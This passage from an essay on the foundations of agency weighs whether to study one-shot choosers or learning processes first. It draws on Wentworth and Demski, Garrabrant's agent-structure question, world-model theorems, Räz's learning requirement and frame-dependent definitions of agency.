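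Derek Parfit described a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit large estates and expects to lose his ideals as he ages. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound to the young man, who is no longer there to release her from her promise. By Demski's standard this is a conflict between agents, although the same man made both requests.

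## Is the agent the learning process or its product, and which should be studied first?

We can study either the process that keeps changing a learner or the chooser that this process has produced so far. When Wentworth and Demski discussed one-shot and dynamic agents in 2019, they disagreed about which to study first and about whether an agent can exist without a learning process behind it.

### Wentworth's case for starting with single choices

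Wentworth proposed that researchers first understand one-shot agents, then describe learning as a process that produces a series of good ones. He did not expect much useful progress from the opposite order.

His first argument used cats as an example. Long before anyone knew about evolution, people recognised that cats pursue goals and worked out some of what cats want and what they can and cannot learn. So it seems possible to study an agent without knowing anything about the process that produced it.

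Wentworth also pointed out that many agents are finite and learn only a little. A cat does not live forever or converge on the best possible behaviour, so a theory of long-run improvement describes it poorly. He wanted to be able to talk about cats as agents in their own right, and he cared about evolution mainly for what it reveals about cats. Likewise, he cared about training in machine learning mainly for what it reveals about the trained system.

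Finally, he argued that a theory of the processes that produce agents needs an account of those agents. We would have to know what an effective one-shot agent looks like before we could ask which processes lead to one.

The cat example supports only part of this. Evolution and the cat's own experience both made it what it is. People could ignore evolution, but they learned about cats by watching them over many days, and part of what they found out was how cats learn.

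### Demski's replies

Demski thought the example overstated the case, since cats don't get everything right on the first try either. He also pointed out that Wentworth himself had compared a single-celled organism to gradient descent, a method of improving by many small steps, rather than to calculating expected utility. To Demski this looked more dynamic than static. He added that the deep learning systems of the time were less generally intelligent than cats, and that what they lacked seemed to have more to do with learning theory than with static decision theory.

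He next replied that people have discussed the static side far more because it is easier to analyse, so the remaining easy discoveries are more likely to be on the dynamic side. Researchers could study agents as learners while setting aside the hardest dynamic problems, such as how to trust a more capable successor.

Demski also objected that Wentworth sometimes spoke as if the two approaches excluded each other, when a learning picture still contains static snapshots.

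Wentworth said Demski had largely convinced him that the problems of dynamic agency are important. Demski agreed that it can be easier to explore a point in a static setting first, where possible, and he did not think Wentworth was making a mistake by working there. But he suspected that they disagreed about more than what to work on.

Demski's point about neglect is a good reason for more people to study learning, but it doesn't show that one theory doesn't need the other. His point about snapshots answers Wentworth's last argument more directly, because a theory of learning describes what learning produces at every stage. That description may not be very informative, though. A logical inductor's prices on any one day can be almost anything, so the theory of logical induction doesn't specify what a good reasoner looks like on a given day. Someone who wants to understand what a cat is doing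 this afternoon would still need the theory Wentworth had in mind.

Wentworth's prediction that starting with learning would bring little progress looks too strong. The theory of logical induction already existed, and Oesterheld and colleagues later applied a similar idea to choice without first explaining what makes a single choice good for an agent with limited computing power.

### Can there be an agent with no learning behind it?

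Wentworth worried that a theory that assumes agents persist and make many decisions will miss agents that act only once. Demski agreed that it would miss something that acts intelligently once, in isolation. But he wondered whether such a thing could be anything other than a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance from randomly moving particles.

He was building on Garrabrant's question from that August about whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant used "agent-like architecture" to mean something like a model of the world, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

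A giant look-up table seems to be a counterexample. One of the two fishing autopilots described earlier reads its decisions from a table. It behaves exactly like the one that calculates them, but it has no model and does no searching. Garrabrant replied that filling in such a table may require something with an agent-like architecture. A simple program could print every possible table, including the good one, but it might take an agent to pick that one out. His full conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention.

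Demski suggested that an agent-like architecture probably has a learning process in its history, just as a good table probably has an agent in its history. This is plausible only if "learning" includes natural selection, since a bacterium can pursue food using inherited responses.

This is a reasonable claim about where agents come from, but it doesn't settle what to study first. We can calculate whether a bridge will hold a lorry without knowing anything about the engineer who designed it. The claim is also compatible with single choices. Someone who makes a will only once has learned from many other decisions, so a theory of learners can cover that choice too.

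Later writers have tried to make Garrabrant's question more precise. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests taking a class of systems, keeping only those that behave like agents, and asking under what conditions they have an agent-like structure. One such condition is a limit on size. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* explains that as the number of entries grows, even an efficiently compressed table eventually needs a longer program than a system that computes the same answers. If the fishing season lasted a year, the autopilot's table would need about 4 × 10¹⁰⁹ rows for the last morning, while the autopilot that calculates would only need to store slightly larger numbers. *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves a modest result of the kind Garrabrant wanted. It models policies as simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, and shows that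 those meeting certain standards of robustness must share a structural feature.

### What competent behaviour reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about one part of Garrabrant's architecture, the model of the world. They consider an environment with finitely many states, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state *s′* after taking act *a* in state *s*. They assume that

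- the agent can see the full state of the environment;
- these probabilities never change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps;
- the agent has at least two acts, and its policy gives a definite act for each history and goal.

A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

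|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which half it pursues. Suppose an autopilot has a 30% chance of a full load each day at the headland. We ask it to choose between raising a white flag and then bringing back at most *k* full loads in 100 days there, or raising a red flag and then bringing back more than *k*. The flag shows which result its policy treats as more likely. If the autopilot always makes the best choice, it raises the red flag when *k* is 29 or less and the white flag when *k* is 30 or more. From where the flag changes, we can infer that the chance is about 30% without looking at the autopilot's code.

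If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on all goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error in this probability is at most 0.07. For an agent that achieves only half the best possible rate, the bound is 0.09. With 10,001 sub-goals and 90% success, it falls to 0.007. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the autopilot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scraping a rock, the bound with 101 sub-goals is nearly 0.005, so an estimate based on its policy may put the danger near zero or at several times its true value.

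Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 acts. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption of competence. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, to cases involving chance, and to less general agents.

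These results help Wentworth, because they apply to any sufficiently competent agent, however it came about. Richens and colleagues say such an agent must have *learned* a model, but the proof uses only the agent's policy, so the result also holds for a policy written by hand. For the same reason, the result doesn't rule out look-up tables. A table that raised the right flags would contain the same information about the headland. The researchers acknowledge that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

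Richens and colleagues also use "world model" narrowly, to mean an estimate of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for things as different as video generators and learned simulators.

They also prove that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate results without its policy revealing anything about the size of these probabilities. The policy has to contain that information only if the agent can pursue goals over several steps. So the simplest kind of one-shot agent, which makes one choice for an immediate result, may be the kind whose behaviour reveals least about its structure. The researchers conclude that an agent with long-term goals will have to do some of its learning while it acts if nobody can learn an accurate model of the world in advance.

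### Agents built ready-made

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that learning is a condition of being an agent, not just the usual way agents arise. In his view, an agent must control what it does, which requires that the mechanism producing its behaviour be its own, and a mechanism becomes the agent's own through learning. He uses "agency" in a thin sense that doesn't require consciousness or explicit reasons.

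Räz illustrates this with projective simulation, a simple learning program. In one version, a defender sees an attacker show a left or right arrow and must move the same way to block the attacker. Each link between an arrow and a move has a weight, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever that move earns a reward in response to that arrow. The defender chooses each move with a probability equal to its share of the total weight for the arrow shown. At first it moves at random. After nine successful moves to the right on seeing the right arrow, it moves right with probability 10/11, or about 91%, when it sees that arrow again.

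Räz doesn't count the first few moves as actions, because they depend entirely on the designers and on chance. The later moves depend on what has worked for the defender, so he thinks they show a very rudimentary form of agency.

One objection is that the designers could have hard-wired the right responses, so that the defender blocked every attack from the first round. Räz replies that the designers, not the defender, would then be in control. If the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, the hard-wired defender cannot adjust and goes from always succeeding to always failing. The learner's success rate also falls, from over 90% to under 10%, but the learner recovers within the next few hundred rounds if its weights fade over time.

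The objector can improve the hard-wired defender by having it repeat a response that earned a reward and switch after one that didn't. This defender copes with the reversal, and its behavior depends on its experience. Räz still denies that it is an agent, because its designers foresaw the change and fixed a response to every possible history. He therefore compares it to a database. A real learner's mechanism must itself be able to change.

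He adds that nobody could build such databases for more complex tasks. A maze of 54 squares, each either open or a wall, has 2⁵⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁶) possible layouts. In one such maze, where the shortest route to the goal takes 14 steps, a learning program needs several hundred steps at first but only about 15 after training.

The practical reply is convincing, but the reply in principle is less so. The designers of the learning defender also chose its learning rule, and that rule fixes the probability of every move after every history. Räz accepts that this limits the defender's control. He describes more flexible versions that can add to their own structure, but these also follow rules that someone gave them, so they differ from the simpler defender at most in how much control they have.

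Räz's view also has odd consequences. If chance assembled an exact copy of a grown cat, it would stalk a mouse as the original does, but Räz would have to say that it is not yet an agent. He also accepts that a program too slow to learn before its environment changes cannot act, so the same program could be an agent in one environment but not in another that changes faster. His view makes more sense if the question is whether behaviour is the agent's own, as in the debates on free will and responsibility that he draws on. If we want to explain or predict what the cat will do next, its history seems to matter only through its effects on the cat's present state.

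### A policy and the system that changes it

The word "agent" is also ambiguous in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook defines a policy as the learning agent's way of behaving at a given time. On this definition, the agent includes both the policy and whatever changes it. But after training, engineers may deploy only the policy, and people often call that the agent too.

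In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) start from the opposite position, that there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy. They define an agent as a function that maps each history to probabilities for the agent's next action. One such function includes everything a learner would ever do, including all the changes in its behavior.

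To bring learning back in, they choose a set of simpler ways of behaving, called a basis. A learning rule σ picks a member of the basis after each history *h*, and the agent behaves as that member would:

agent(h) = σ(h)(h)

For a neural network, the basis might contain every possible setting of its weights, and the learning rule would be the method that adjusts them. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent can be described as searching through a basis in this way. An agent may eventually settle on one member for good. One that never does is a *continual learning agent* relative to that basis. A problem is one of *continual reinforcement learning* if all the best agents for it are of this kind.

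One of their example environments has ten mazes with different walls and rewards. At each step, the current maze has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being replaced by another, and the agent can't see which one it is in. A fixed policy that suits one maze will be wrong for the next. The researchers compared two learners that estimate the value of each act. One always moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards the latest evidence, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it effectively stopped learning. The first received more reward on average over 250 runs.

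Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. Suppose the woman with the boat alternates between her usual ground and the headland every day, whatever she catches. If the basis contains only "always go to the usual ground" and "always go to the headland", she never settles on either, so by this definition she never stops learning. If we add "alternate" to the basis, she has settled from the first day. The second description seems better, since she ignores her catches, but the definition gives no reason to prefer it.

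Abel and colleagues recognise that the definition of continual learning depends on the basis, and prove that changing the basis can almost always turn a continual learning problem into an ordinary one. They conjecture that any such definition must depend on some arbitrary point of reference. They add that memory and computing power limit a designer's choice of basis in practice. A designer without these limits could include the best response to every history in the basis, leaving nothing to search for. The need to keep learning therefore comes partly from limits like those of an embedded agent.

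Other papers have adopted this definition, including *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025). *Position* (2026) uses it to argue that reinforcement learners should keep learning after deployment. It contrasts a program that engineers periodically retrain with one that controls when and how it updates. The first program is a fixed policy between updates, but if we count the engineers as part of the system, the system keeps learning.

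### When the assumption of a fixed policy misleads

Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, describes twelve mistakes that people or machines can make by treating themselves or others as agents with fixed policies.

Someone who procrastinates over a tax return sees that filing it is worthwhile but that waiting a day would do no harm. They assume that whatever part of them recognises the value of filing will still recognise it next week. But they may forget, and each delay strengthens the habit of delaying.

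Flint finds a similar mistake in Newcomb's problem. A person may think, "I am the sort of person who takes both boxes, the predictor knows this, and so the large box is empty whatever I do," and then take both. Flint replies that people have no such fixed decision rule, and that a good enough predictor would know this.

The assumption can also mislead observers. Inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's goals from their behaviour, usually on the assumption that the goals stay the same. A machine that used it to learn what a child wants might go on serving those wishes after the child had outgrown them. Flint thinks designers make a related mistake when they assume an AI system must have a fixed decision rule. They conclude that they have to solve every problem before handing over control, and overlook designs that would let people keep making corrections.

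A defender of fixed policies can answer that the procrastinator does have a fixed policy, in the broad sense that Abel and colleagues use. It specifies what she will do after every history, including that she will probably forget after twenty delays. She was right to think that she had a policy, but wrong about what it was.

This works for changes that come through an agent's observations, but an embedded agent can also change in other ways. Drinking at a party changes how the man will judge the ice, and a fault in a robot's memory may change how it steers. To include these changes in a policy, we would have to count the alcohol or the fault as an observation, which would redraw the line between agent and environment. Flint also points out that if every part of a policy can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer hold.

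### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices like these. They start from an account with four conditions, and argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each one:

| Condition | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | Where to draw it | A person using a stick, with or without the stick |
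| It is the source of its own actions | Which variables to include in a causal model | The same system may appear as an agent in one model but not in another |
| It has a goal | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat stuck at 20° can be said to aim at 20° |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A working thermostat changes its output but follows the same rule |

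The choice about goals is necessary because any behaviour fits some goal. For example, every policy is optimal for an agent that values all outcomes equally. Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof for later work.

Their argument explains why Räz's line between a learner and a database is hard to draw. If the basis consists of the two policies "move with the arrow" and "move against the arrow", his improved hard-wired defender adapts, because it switches between them in response to its rewards. If we instead treat each defender's rule for all histories as one policy, neither the hard-wired defender nor the learning defender ever changes policy.

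Some descriptions are better than others. A thermostat will respond to a colder room in the same way whether or not we call it an agent. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that we could judge frames by how well they predict or explain. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) similarly treats attributing agency as a modelling choice that we make for its predictive power.

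By that standard, Wentworth and Demski needn't agree on whether a cat is a learning process or the product of one. To predict whether the cat will go through an open door this afternoon, we can treat its habits as fixed. But to predict what it will do a month after we install a cat flap, we need to know how it learns.
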